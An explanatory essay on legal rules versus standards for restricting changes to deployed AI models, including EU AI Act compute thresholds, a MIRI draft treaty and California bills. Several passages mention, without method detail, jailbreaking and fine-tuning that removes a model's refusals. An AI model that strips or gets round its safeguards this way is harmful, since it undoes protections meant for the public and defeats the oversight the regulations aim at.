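# Rules and standards for restricting changes to deployed AI models

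## What modifying a deployed model involves, and how a rule differs from a standard

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which determine how the model behaves. Companies that release these models expect other people to adapt them. People train them further on contracts or medical notes, connect them to search engines or payment systems, or undo the training that makes them refuse certain requests. A modification is any such change made after the model first becomes available. Many modifications are trivial, but a few produce a model that nobody has tested, even if the developer tested the original carefully.

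Governments have begun to restrict such changes or attach duties to them, most prominently in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Lawyers have long distinguished between two kinds of restriction, rules and standards. A rule sets a line that anyone can check, such as a cap on the computing used for further training. A standard describes what the restriction is meant to prevent, such as changes that make a model significantly more dangerous, and a regulator or court decides case by case what falls under it.

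### Deployed models and who can change them

The AI Act's term for the moment of deployment is "placing on the market". For general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models able to do a wide range of distinct tasks, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples: a download from a public repository, access through a cloud service, a chatbot on a website, a phone app, or a physical copy. The Commission, the EU's executive body, also counts a model that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that keeping a model in-house does not by itself keep it outside the Act.

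How someone can modify a model depends on where its weights are. Some developers publish the weights, so a modifier can keep a full copy on their own machines and change any number in it. The developer cannot see these changes or take the copy back. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. These customers can do only what the developer allows. That often includes further training, in which the customer uploads examples and the developer runs the training and hosts the resulting model.

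*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that people who modify open-weight models can make deeper changes with less oversight, but may also be better placed to find and fix the risks they create than people who have only API access. When a customer supplies the data and the company runs the training through an API, it is unclear who modified the model. The Commission decides case by case, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor.

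Many people modify existing models. Williams and colleagues reported that Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, hosted over 900,000, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023.

### The kinds of change, from shallow to deep

Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the ways of customising a model by depth. The shallowest is the prompt, the text a model receives as input. A business can write standing instructions that precede every customer's message, and these alone can give a model a persona, a subject and a list of things to avoid. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, are similarly shallow.

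In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds passages relevant to the user's question to the prompt, so that the model answers from, for example, a company's own manuals as well as its training. Replacing the manuals changes the answers without changing the model.

Added tools do not appear in Hacker and Holweg's table, but they belong about here. A program around the model reads its output, runs the search or code it specifies, and feeds the result back as new input. Repeating this in a loop lets a model that could only write text book flights or probe a network. Williams and colleagues class such additions as changes to a model's "externals", as opposed to its "internals", the weights.

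Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on new examples, typically far fewer than the original training used. Each batch of examples shifts the weights slightly. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are questions paired with good answers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers that are added to them, so the modification can be shared as a small separate file. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it doesn't give the model answers to copy. Instead, the model produces its own answers, people or another AI model score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

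Distillation is at the far end of Hacker and Holweg's ranking. It means training a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate an existing model's outputs. The original's weights don't change. The new model has its own weights and some of the original's abilities, so people can reasonably disagree about whether this is a modification or simply a second model.

Of all these, only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alter the weights of the deployed model. But Hacker and Holweg do not judge how serious a modification is only by whether it alters the weights. As *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises their proposal, they put jailbreaking (wording an input to get round a model's safeguards) in the same serious category as reinforcement learning, and minor fine-tuning in the lighter category with retrieval.

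Shallow modifications also raise a legal difficulty. Prompts, documents and tools change the system around a model, and the AI Act imposes different duties on providers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems. A provider is the party that places a model or system on the market and carries the main duties. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, it remains unsettled where the model stops and the system begins, and how much change makes a new model.

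### Measuring a training run

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are training, and training has a size that one can estimate. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. For large language models of the "dense" type, in which every weight takes part in processing every piece of text, the Commission gives the usual approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights), and D is the number of training tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, takes about four more.

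One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. If a hospital then fine-tunes this model on a billion tokens of its own text, the equivalent of several thousand books, the same formula gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one part in 3,300 of the original. The parameter count cancels out, so the relative size of a fine-tuning run is the number of new tokens divided by the number of original ones. The hospital's run is far below one-third of the original compute, the Commission's indicative threshold above which a modifier takes on a provider's duties.

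A developer who lacks a token count can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. Neither method counts a new prompt, document collection or tool, because adding these involves no training.

### Why regulators care

Modifying a model can give it new abilities, often for a small fraction of the original training cost, and can also remove protections. Williams and colleagues use the example of a developer who trains a model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a modifier who trains the refusal out. If the law places duties only on the original developer, the modifier has undone what those duties achieved. In their executive summary, Williams and colleagues distinguish deliberate increases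 in risk from accidental ones, such as a legitimate improvement that is also useful for causing harm.

In other cases, the model barely changes but its setting does. Hacker and Holweg contrast a model that writes a funny birthday poem with the same kind of model giving mental health advice. Their examples of what could go wrong correspond closely to the kinds of modification. A retrieval system could direct maintenance workers to outdated instructions and endanger them, or an insurance chatbot could learn discrimination from a company's historical data and apply it to new customers.

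It is harder to say how much harm modified models have already done. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce" as of 2025. They suspect this is partly because it is difficult to trace a harm to a particular modification, and partly because press coverage tends to name the product but not the underlying model. That explanation is plausible, but the argument for regulation still rests more on demonstrations of what modifiers can do than on documented harm.

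### Bans, permits and triggered duties

A legislature can forbid a modification outright. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, which Williams and colleagues describe, targeted altered models more directly, with an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

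Under a permit system, by contrast, a change is lawful if the regulator has approved it. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices. Along with a device, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future modifications such as retraining, the protocol for carrying them out, and the criteria a modified version must meet. Once the agency authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new marketing submission, so one approval can cover many changes if the manufacturer foresaw them.

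The AI Act mostly relies on duties that a change triggers, and nobody needs permission to make the change. A third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's obligations, which apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The Act defines a substantial modification as an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A modifier may well abandon a project to avoid these obligations, so the practical difference between a duty and a ban depends on how burdensome the duty is.

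Any of these forms of restriction can depend on a number or on a judgement. A government could ban fine-tuning above a fixed amount of compute, or require a permit for any change that "materially increases risk".

### Content before the act, or after it

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule gets it before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, when an official or a court applies the standard to what someone has done.

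The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) observes in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that a police officer enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour has the power to determine how fast a car was going, but not to decide what speed is unlawful or who deserves an exception. If the law said only "drive reasonably", a driver doing 50 in heavy rain would have to guess whether that speed was lawful, and might not find out until a court ruled months later. A case under the 55 limit can also reach court months later, but the court then checks the car's speed against a limit the driver could have known all along.

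Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to write, since someone has to work out the right content in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for officials judging them, so it matters how often the conduct comes up. He also argues that when people can easily work out how a rule applies to them, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided later. He distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set, regardless of complexity, so a speed limit that varied with vehicle, weather and hour would still be a rule.

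For AI, Williams and colleagues offer two criteria for deciding which modifiers a law should cover. One covers anyone who has used more than a set amount of compute to modify a model. The other covers anyone with reason to believe that their modifications are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. An engineer can check the compute criterion before starting by doing the multiplication above. Under the risk criterion, the engineer has to predict what the changed model will do and how a regulator will judge it. Williams and colleagues expect the risk criterion to fit the law's aims better and to need updating less often as techniques change, but to leave it uncertain who is covered.

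### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Schauer explains that rules misfire because every rule generalises. A restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy diners. The ban is over-inclusive because it excludes well-behaved guide dogs, which are harmless, and under-inclusive because it does not cover bears and pigs, which would annoy diners much more. A minimum driving age of sixteen has both faults too, since some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some forty-year-olds do not. Schauer calls a generalisation entrenched when officials follow it even in cases where it fails to serve its justification, and he holds that this makes it a rule.

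Training compute is open to the same errors because it is a measurable proxy for the risk the law is meant to address. A very large fine-tuning run that teaches a model to translate into Finnish might cross a compute threshold without endangering anyone, while a tiny run that removes a model's refusals might fall far below it.

The Commission already applies one of its numerical thresholds with this in mind. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if the model generates language, or turns text into images or video, and its training used more than 10²³ FLOP. It would exclude a model that only transcribes speech, even one trained with ten times that much compute, because the model does one narrow job. An exceptionally versatile model below the threshold would count as general-purpose. In Schauer's terms, the threshold is a rule of thumb, because officials may look past the number to the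 reason for it. It still spares many developers uncertainty about whether their models count.

Officials who are free to correct a rule's errors can also make new ones, as Schauer explains in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Limiting their discretion makes those mistakes rarer but brings back over- and under-inclusion. Admitting the guide dog seems a modest use of authority, while throwing out a customer's pig under a rule about dogs seems a larger one, though Schauer notes that this depends on how much one fears officials who overreach. That fear is reasonable with AI models. A regulator who waives a duty for a harmless large fine-tune will meet fewer complaints than one who fines somebody for a small fine-tune that no published threshold covered.

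### Purpose tests and effect tests

There are two kinds of standards for modifications, and they are easily confused. A purpose test concerns what a change is meant to do, and an effect test concerns what it does to the model or to the people it affects.

The EU's new ban on sexual imagery contains purpose tests. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), it covers placing an AI system on the market with the purpose of creating the forbidden content, and using a system for that purpose. It also covers marketing a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent such content, even if the seller had no such purpose. Under the Commission's effect test for general-purpose models, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models). The one-third threshold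 is a measurable proxy for that effect.

The purpose test and the effect test can give opposite results. A researcher who strips out a model's refusals to study how they work has a good purpose but produces a dangerous model. Someone who tries to fine-tune a model to write malware and fails has a bad purpose but produces no harmful effect. A purpose test also misses accidental damage to safeguards. Investigators look for evidence of purpose in advertisements, internal messages and the choice of training data, and they measure effect by testing the model before and after the change.

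### Avoidance and evasion

People can get past a restriction by avoiding it or evading it. Avoidance means obeying the letter of the restriction while defeating its aim, like a diner who reads "No dogs allowed" and brings a pig. Evasion means breaking the restriction and hiding the breach, like a diner who brings a dog in a bag. A company can avoid a compute cap by splitting one large training run into several that each fall below the cap, if the drafters forgot to require that the runs be counted together. It can evade the cap by doing the large run and reporting a smaller figure.

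Avoidance depends on a rule being under-inclusive, so better drafting can reduce it. A standard leaves less room for avoidance because it has little exact wording to exploit. A driver cannot comply with "drive reasonably" by driving unreasonably in some way the legislature failed to mention. But a modifier can still lie about a purpose or fail to disclose an effect under a standard, just as they can report a false compute figure under a rule. Redrafting does not prevent this kind of deception, so someone has to inspect the modification.

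## The case for measurable limits

Supporters of measurable limits mostly accept that a compute threshold will catch some harmless changes and miss some dangerous ones. They defend it because developers and officials can apply it while a change is still being planned. The developers are often small companies with no legal department, and they want to know whether the rules allow a change before they rent the chips. Officials have to check many such plans quickly. Under a treaty, they would have to check the plans of a rival government, which would contest any judgement that went against it.

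### An answer before training starts

Compute is one of the few facts about a training run that a developer has to settle in advance. According to the recitals of the AI Act (its opening explanatory paragraphs), training large models takes so much planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, that providers can know before training ends whether they will cross a threshold. The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate their total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk, they must notify the Commission within two weeks.

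The compute for a fine-tuning run is even easier to estimate, because the engineer knows the model's size and chooses the data and the number of passes over it. Repeated passes count, so training three times on ten million tokens makes D 30 million in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. One model in the Commission's annex reached about 10 trillion training tokens by passing 164 times over a dataset of 61 billion.

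No similar calculation gives a model's abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in it that they would rather limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they settle for compute as "an available proxy". The Commission also chose compute, because it thought it infeasible to list precisely the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to perform. It conceded that compute is an imperfect proxy and said that it may add benchmarks later.

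The argument from unpredictability is stronger for new models than for modifications. Someone fine-tuning a model can test its existing abilities first, and training it on a few thousand legal contracts is unlikely to give it a chemist's skills. The argument is somewhat stronger when the change is large or when the modifier plans to publish the weights, because a test that reveals a dangerous ability after release comes too late. Scher and colleagues want a cap partly to reduce the risk of this kind of irreversible mistake, in which a developer accidentally crosses an unforeseen capability threshold.

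### Cheap to apply and hard to bend

The Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check" because so many developers have to work out whether the Act's duties apply to them. This applies Kaplow's point about frequent conduct to AI. If 90,000 people were each modifying a model, and a vague standard obliged each of them to buy an hour of legal advice, one lawyer would need about 45 years to supply it all. The real figure could be very different, but the total of any cost that falls on each modifier separately grows in proportion to the number of modifiers.

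In EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, says the legal certainty the guidelines provide will help companies "from start-ups to major developers" to innovate with confidence. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, called the 10²³ FLOP criterion for general-purpose models fairly straightforward and easy for companies to assess. That is probably true of companies assessing their own models, but outsiders have a harder time. The same article reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be above it.

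Some of the relief for small firms comes from how high the threshold is, not from its being a number. The Commission set its threshold for modifiers so high that almost nobody reaches it. A regulator could provide much the same relief by publishing a standard with a long list of exempt changes. However, a numerical threshold also applies to changes the regulator did not think to list.

A numerical limit also constrains officials. Two companies that do the same training run on the same model get the same ruling, even if one of them is unpopular. Scher and colleagues think this matters most between states. They point out that quantitative caps are common in international agreements because they prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language. If a treaty between the United States and China banned "dangerous" modifications, each government would have an incentive to judge the other's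 models dangerous. They could still disagree about whether a training run used 9 × 10²² or 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but records could settle that.

### The Commission's one-third threshold

The AI Act's recitals say that developers can turn a general-purpose model into a new one by modifying or fine-tuning it, but the Act does not define when this has happened. In July 2025 the European Commission adopted a test based on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. The test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, and the measurable indicator is whether the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

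The Commission chose a share of the original compute rather than a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed limit would let someone modifying a small model use far more data than someone modifying a large one. With a ratio, both reach the threshold when their new training tokens exceed a third of the original ones.

The Commission expects a change of this size to matter. Authorities and companies building on the model may need to know that its properties have changed. The modifier has probably used a lot of data, which makes copyright relevant. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission also thinks the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the new risks. These are reasons for a high threshold, but the guidelines contain no calculation or experiment showing that a third is better than a quarter or a half. The Commission accepts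 that few modifications may cross the threshold at present and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

For a model without systemic risk, the Commission's total includes only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. The total is broader when the Commission is deciding whether a model carries systemic risk. For example, if a developer generates 100 training examples with a model and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly accessible. The total excludes safety tests and other purely diagnostic work, as well as the training of a larger model that a smaller one imitates through distillation.

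### When the original compute is unknown

Many modifiers do not know how much compute went into the model they are changing. If the provider has not told them and they cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the ratio with a fixed amount. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

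These fallbacks treat a model whose training compute is unknown as if it were the smallest in its class. General-purpose models are normally trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, so a third of the real figure will normally be higher than the fallback, often much higher. A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute therefore usually faces a stricter limit than one who does. The reverse can happen when the Commission has designated a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, because a third of its real compute is then below the fallback.

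The Act does little to get the missing compute figure to the modifiers who need it. According to the European Commission's summary of the guidelines, the documentation that providers keep for the authorities includes computational resources. The separate documentation for companies building on the model covers its intended tasks, technical integration, inputs and outputs, and training data. A modifier may therefore face the stricter threshold because it lacks a figure that the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for these models, could obtain on request.

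The fallback at least preserves the main benefit of a measurable limit, which is that the modifier always has some answer before acting. It also gives modifiers a reason to look for better information. But the original provider, who holds that information, loses nothing by staying silent.

### What the modifier and the original provider owe

A modifier who crosses the threshold takes on only some of the original provider's duties. The Commission asks for technical documentation of the modification only, and for a copyright policy and a public summary covering only the newly used data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Someone who publishes the modified model and its weights free of charge under a free and open licence can skip the technical documentation and the representative, but must still provide the copyright policy and the data summary.

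The burden is much heavier if the original model had systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model is also among the most advanced. The modifier must notify the Commission, state the compute to two significant figures and explain how they estimated it. They must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Fines for providers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

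The threshold does not apply to the original provider's own changes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission's preliminary guidelines would have treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the threshold then proposed for a general-purpose model. The final guidelines dropped this rule. A model's life now begins with its large pre-training run, and any changes the provider makes afterwards, before or after release, belong to the same model. A company could fine-tune its own model with half the original compute, and it would legally remain the same model.

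The treatment of the original provider is less lenient than it sounds, because the provider's existing duties also cover its own changes. It has to update the documentation throughout the model's life and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. It must also keep a running total of compute, because later training can take a model over 10²⁵ FLOP. Still, the Commission applies a numerical threshold to outside modifiers and continuing obligations to the provider, so identical training runs can be treated very differently. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the treatment may depend on who controls the weights.

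### How firm the threshold is, and what enforcement has followed

The one-third threshold is less certain than it looks. The Commission calls it indicative, insists on case-by-case assessment, and notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission says explicitly that its 10²³ criterion may misclassify exceptional models in either direction. It does not say this about the one-third threshold, so a modifier who does a small but consequential run cannot tell how far they can rely on staying below it. The Commission's shorter public summary is more categorical, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A small firm would reasonably read that as a promise, but the guidelines do not make one.

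The Commission appears not to have revised the July 2025 text, but it has added to it. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a later question-and-answer document from the AI Office, under which a modifier's obligations may depend on the level of modification and on operational control over the resulting system. An engineer cannot determine operational control from a compute estimate, so the addition makes those obligations a little less predictable.

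The legislation around the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold has changed very little. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that the provisions on general-purpose models kept their timetable. But the figure itself is contested. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would also raise the systemic-risk fallback for modifiers, which is set at a third of it.

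The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

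In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) pointed out that the requests do not in themselves establish a breach. No enforcement action that depends on the one-third threshold has become public. This is to be expected because so few modifiers cross the threshold, but it also means that nobody has yet tested in a dispute how much protection it gives.

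### MIRI's cap on post-training

Scher and colleagues propose stricter limits on compute to prevent artificial superintelligence, which their draft agreement defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits worldwide. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues do not expect one to do so soon.

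The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. The post-training cap is lower because it covers any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have published the weights of many such models, so no treaty could stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think one could stop people from making large modifications to them.

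Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP but below the level of the ban would have to report it beforehand to an international technical body, with the training code, the data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve it in writing. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need neither approval nor oversight. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach that level, so hobbyists would be unlikely to reach it by accident.

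Developers working above 10²² FLOP could use only methods from a whitelist kept by the technical body. The whitelist is meant to keep them from trying new methods that extract more ability from each operation, which a compute cap alone would allow. It works as a rule because an inspector need only compare the training code with the list. Deciding what belongs on the list takes judgement, as does granting exemptions, which the technical body could do for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it deemed safe.

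The technical body could also change the compute limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold immediately for 30 days. The change would then lapse unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The draft allows this flexibility because better algorithms are expected to make models more capable at the same compute. It set the 10²⁴ limit on new models slightly below the level of leading models at the time, partly to leave a margin for such progress.

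Scher and colleagues' main precedent for a numerical cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. They credit the treaty with somewhat hindering the development of larger warheads, and note that more capable AI models have similarly needed larger training runs. They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991 to show that states have accepted limits below what they already had. The naval treaty required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

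The nuclear precedent supports the claim that rivals can agree on a numerical limit, but it is weaker on other points. A test's yield is the force of the explosion itself, whereas compute is an input less directly related to danger. The 1974 treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two governments had argued over how to measure yields and negotiated better methods. The equivalent problem for AI is monitoring the chips.

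Unlike the Commission's ratio, the MIRI cap is a fixed amount of compute, so it allows less data for a larger model. The Commission wanted to avoid this effect, but it may be acceptable or even useful in a treaty aimed at the most capable systems. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's cap is about 3% of the original compute, and the Commission's threshold is 33%.

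### California's change of method

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill set separate thresholds for training and fine-tuning. Until 2027, it would have applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency would have set the numbers.

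For the smallest covered models, 3 × 10²⁵ is three-tenths of the original compute, close to the one-third that the Commission chose a year later. But the Californian threshold was fixed, so it was a smaller share of the compute used for larger models. Under the bill, a copy fine-tuned with less compute than the threshold was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The threshold thus divided responsibility between the original developer and the modifier. Under the Commission's guidelines, by contrast, a modifier below the threshold has no duties as a model provider, and the original provider is not automatically responsible for the modifier's changes.

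Newsom objected to regulating by size, warning in his veto message that a law focused on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became equally dangerous. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, nevertheless kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a "frontier model". It dropped the separate threshold for fine-tuning and instead uses one total, which covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model.

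A company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning therefore reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and crosses the threshold. The statute is less clear about people who modify another company's model. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power the person has used or intends to use, so the natural reading is that someone who adds a small fine-tuning run to another company's frontier model does not become one. SB 1047 had set a numerical threshold for this case.

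SB 53 also requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but it sets no compute threshold for such modifications. California therefore uses a measurable limit to decide which companies the law covers, but leaves open to interpretation which of their changes require a report.

### One change under each design

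Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk. If a small company then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of its customer correspondence, that takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 million, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the original compute. Sixteen H100 chips would finish in under five minutes at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. The company can establish with one multiplication that the change is far below every limit in every design, including the fallback for an unknown original.

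The designs treat a change of 5 × 10²² FLOP differently. For this model, that means training on about 120 billion tokens, which would take the same 16 chips about 36 days. The token column in the table shows how much data a modifier of this model would have to train on to reach each threshold.

| Design | Line (FLOP) | Tokens to reach it | Result for a change of 5 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, original compute known | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion | Below: the modifier does not become a provider |
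| Commission, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion | Above: the modifier becomes a provider, with duties limited to the change |
| MIRI, approval and monitoring | 10²² | 24 billion | Above: inspectors must approve, and only whitelisted methods are allowed |
| MIRI, ban on post-training | 10²³ | 240 billion | Below: the change is not banned |
| SB 1047, fine-tuning line | 3 × 10²⁵ | 71 trillion | Outside the bill, because the original is not a covered model |
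| SB 53, combined total | 10²⁶ | 220 trillion | Outside the law: the total is about 6.35 × 10²⁴ |

Under the Commission's guidelines, whether a change to a model exceeds the threshold can depend on whether the modifier can find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original. Here, the threshold that applies if the modifier can do so is about 63 times higher than the fallback that applies otherwise. Even if the modifier has overestimated the compute used for the change by the permitted 30%, the real figure is 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, still slightly above the fallback. If the provider has published the number of training tokens, the modifier can work out the original compute in a minute and the duties no longer apply.

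The treaty's limits do not refer to the original compute, so they apply in the same way whether or not it is known. The modifier needs no information from the original developer, but does need the written consent of two governments for a change that the Commission would leave alone if it had the compute figures.

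## The case for tests of purpose and effect

A company that changes only a model's instructions uses no training compute, so it stays below every compute limit. It can still turn a general chatbot into a tool that helps decide who gets a job interview. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a company that sends a job description and a batch of CVs to a chat system through an API, with a prompt its engineers wrote for the task. The system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. Under the AI Act, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a high-risk purpose.

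The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) is a Brussels think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote the paper in a personal capacity. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series it belongs to. These companies build or use systems that the Act may cover, so they have an interest in how broadly regulators interpret it. That interest matters more when judging the paper's recommendations than its examples.

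### Changes that a purpose or effect test can reach

The danger in the shortlist case is that the system ranks people unfairly. A regulator who looks at the system's purpose will find that danger whether engineers spent an afternoon writing a prompt or a month fine-tuning the model.

The same is true of other risky changes that involve no training, such as added tools, new document collections and loosened filters. CERRE also counts organisational changes, such as new arrangements for human oversight. For example, an employer might stop asking a manager to read the applications that the software rejects. The software would be the same, but nobody would catch its mistakes. An effect test can cover this change, but measuring the model would not detect it.

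An effect test also lets harmless changes through at any size, including the large Finnish translation run that a compute threshold might catch.

Williams and colleagues are probably right to expect that an effect test would need updating less often, since a new training method would not require rewriting the phrase "significantly more dangerous". Regulators would still have to find new ways of testing for danger, which reduces this advantage.

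There is also no published threshold that a modifier could stay just under. Companies may still word a product's purpose narrowly to escape the test. But Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) explains that the intended purpose comes from promotional materials as well as instructions and technical documentation, so a company that claims a narrow purpose would also have to advertise the product narrowly.

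The EU's new ban on AI-generated sexual imagery shows how finely a purpose test can distinguish between users. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, leave developers free to build the technical capability. A business or other organisation breaks the law if it uses a lawful system to make the forbidden images, whether or not it gets round the system's safeguards, but not if it produces one by accident. A compute limit would treat all these users alike, because they could be running the same model.

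### How a modifier becomes a provider

Under the EU's AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already subjects to special checks, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk, with some exceptions, if its intended use appears on a list covering eight areas, including education, credit and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

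Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For most systems on the list, the provider does this without an outside body. The assessment fixes the system's intended purpose, and the provider can also use it to set out changes it expects to make later.

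Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification against that baseline, as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. CERRE's examples of changes that affect compliance include retraining that makes a system more or less accurate for particular groups of people, and added functions that let it use outside tools and act with more autonomy.

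Even large changes do not require a new assessment if the provider described them beforehand and the system stays within the limits the provider assessed. A system that goes on learning from its users can therefore change a great deal.

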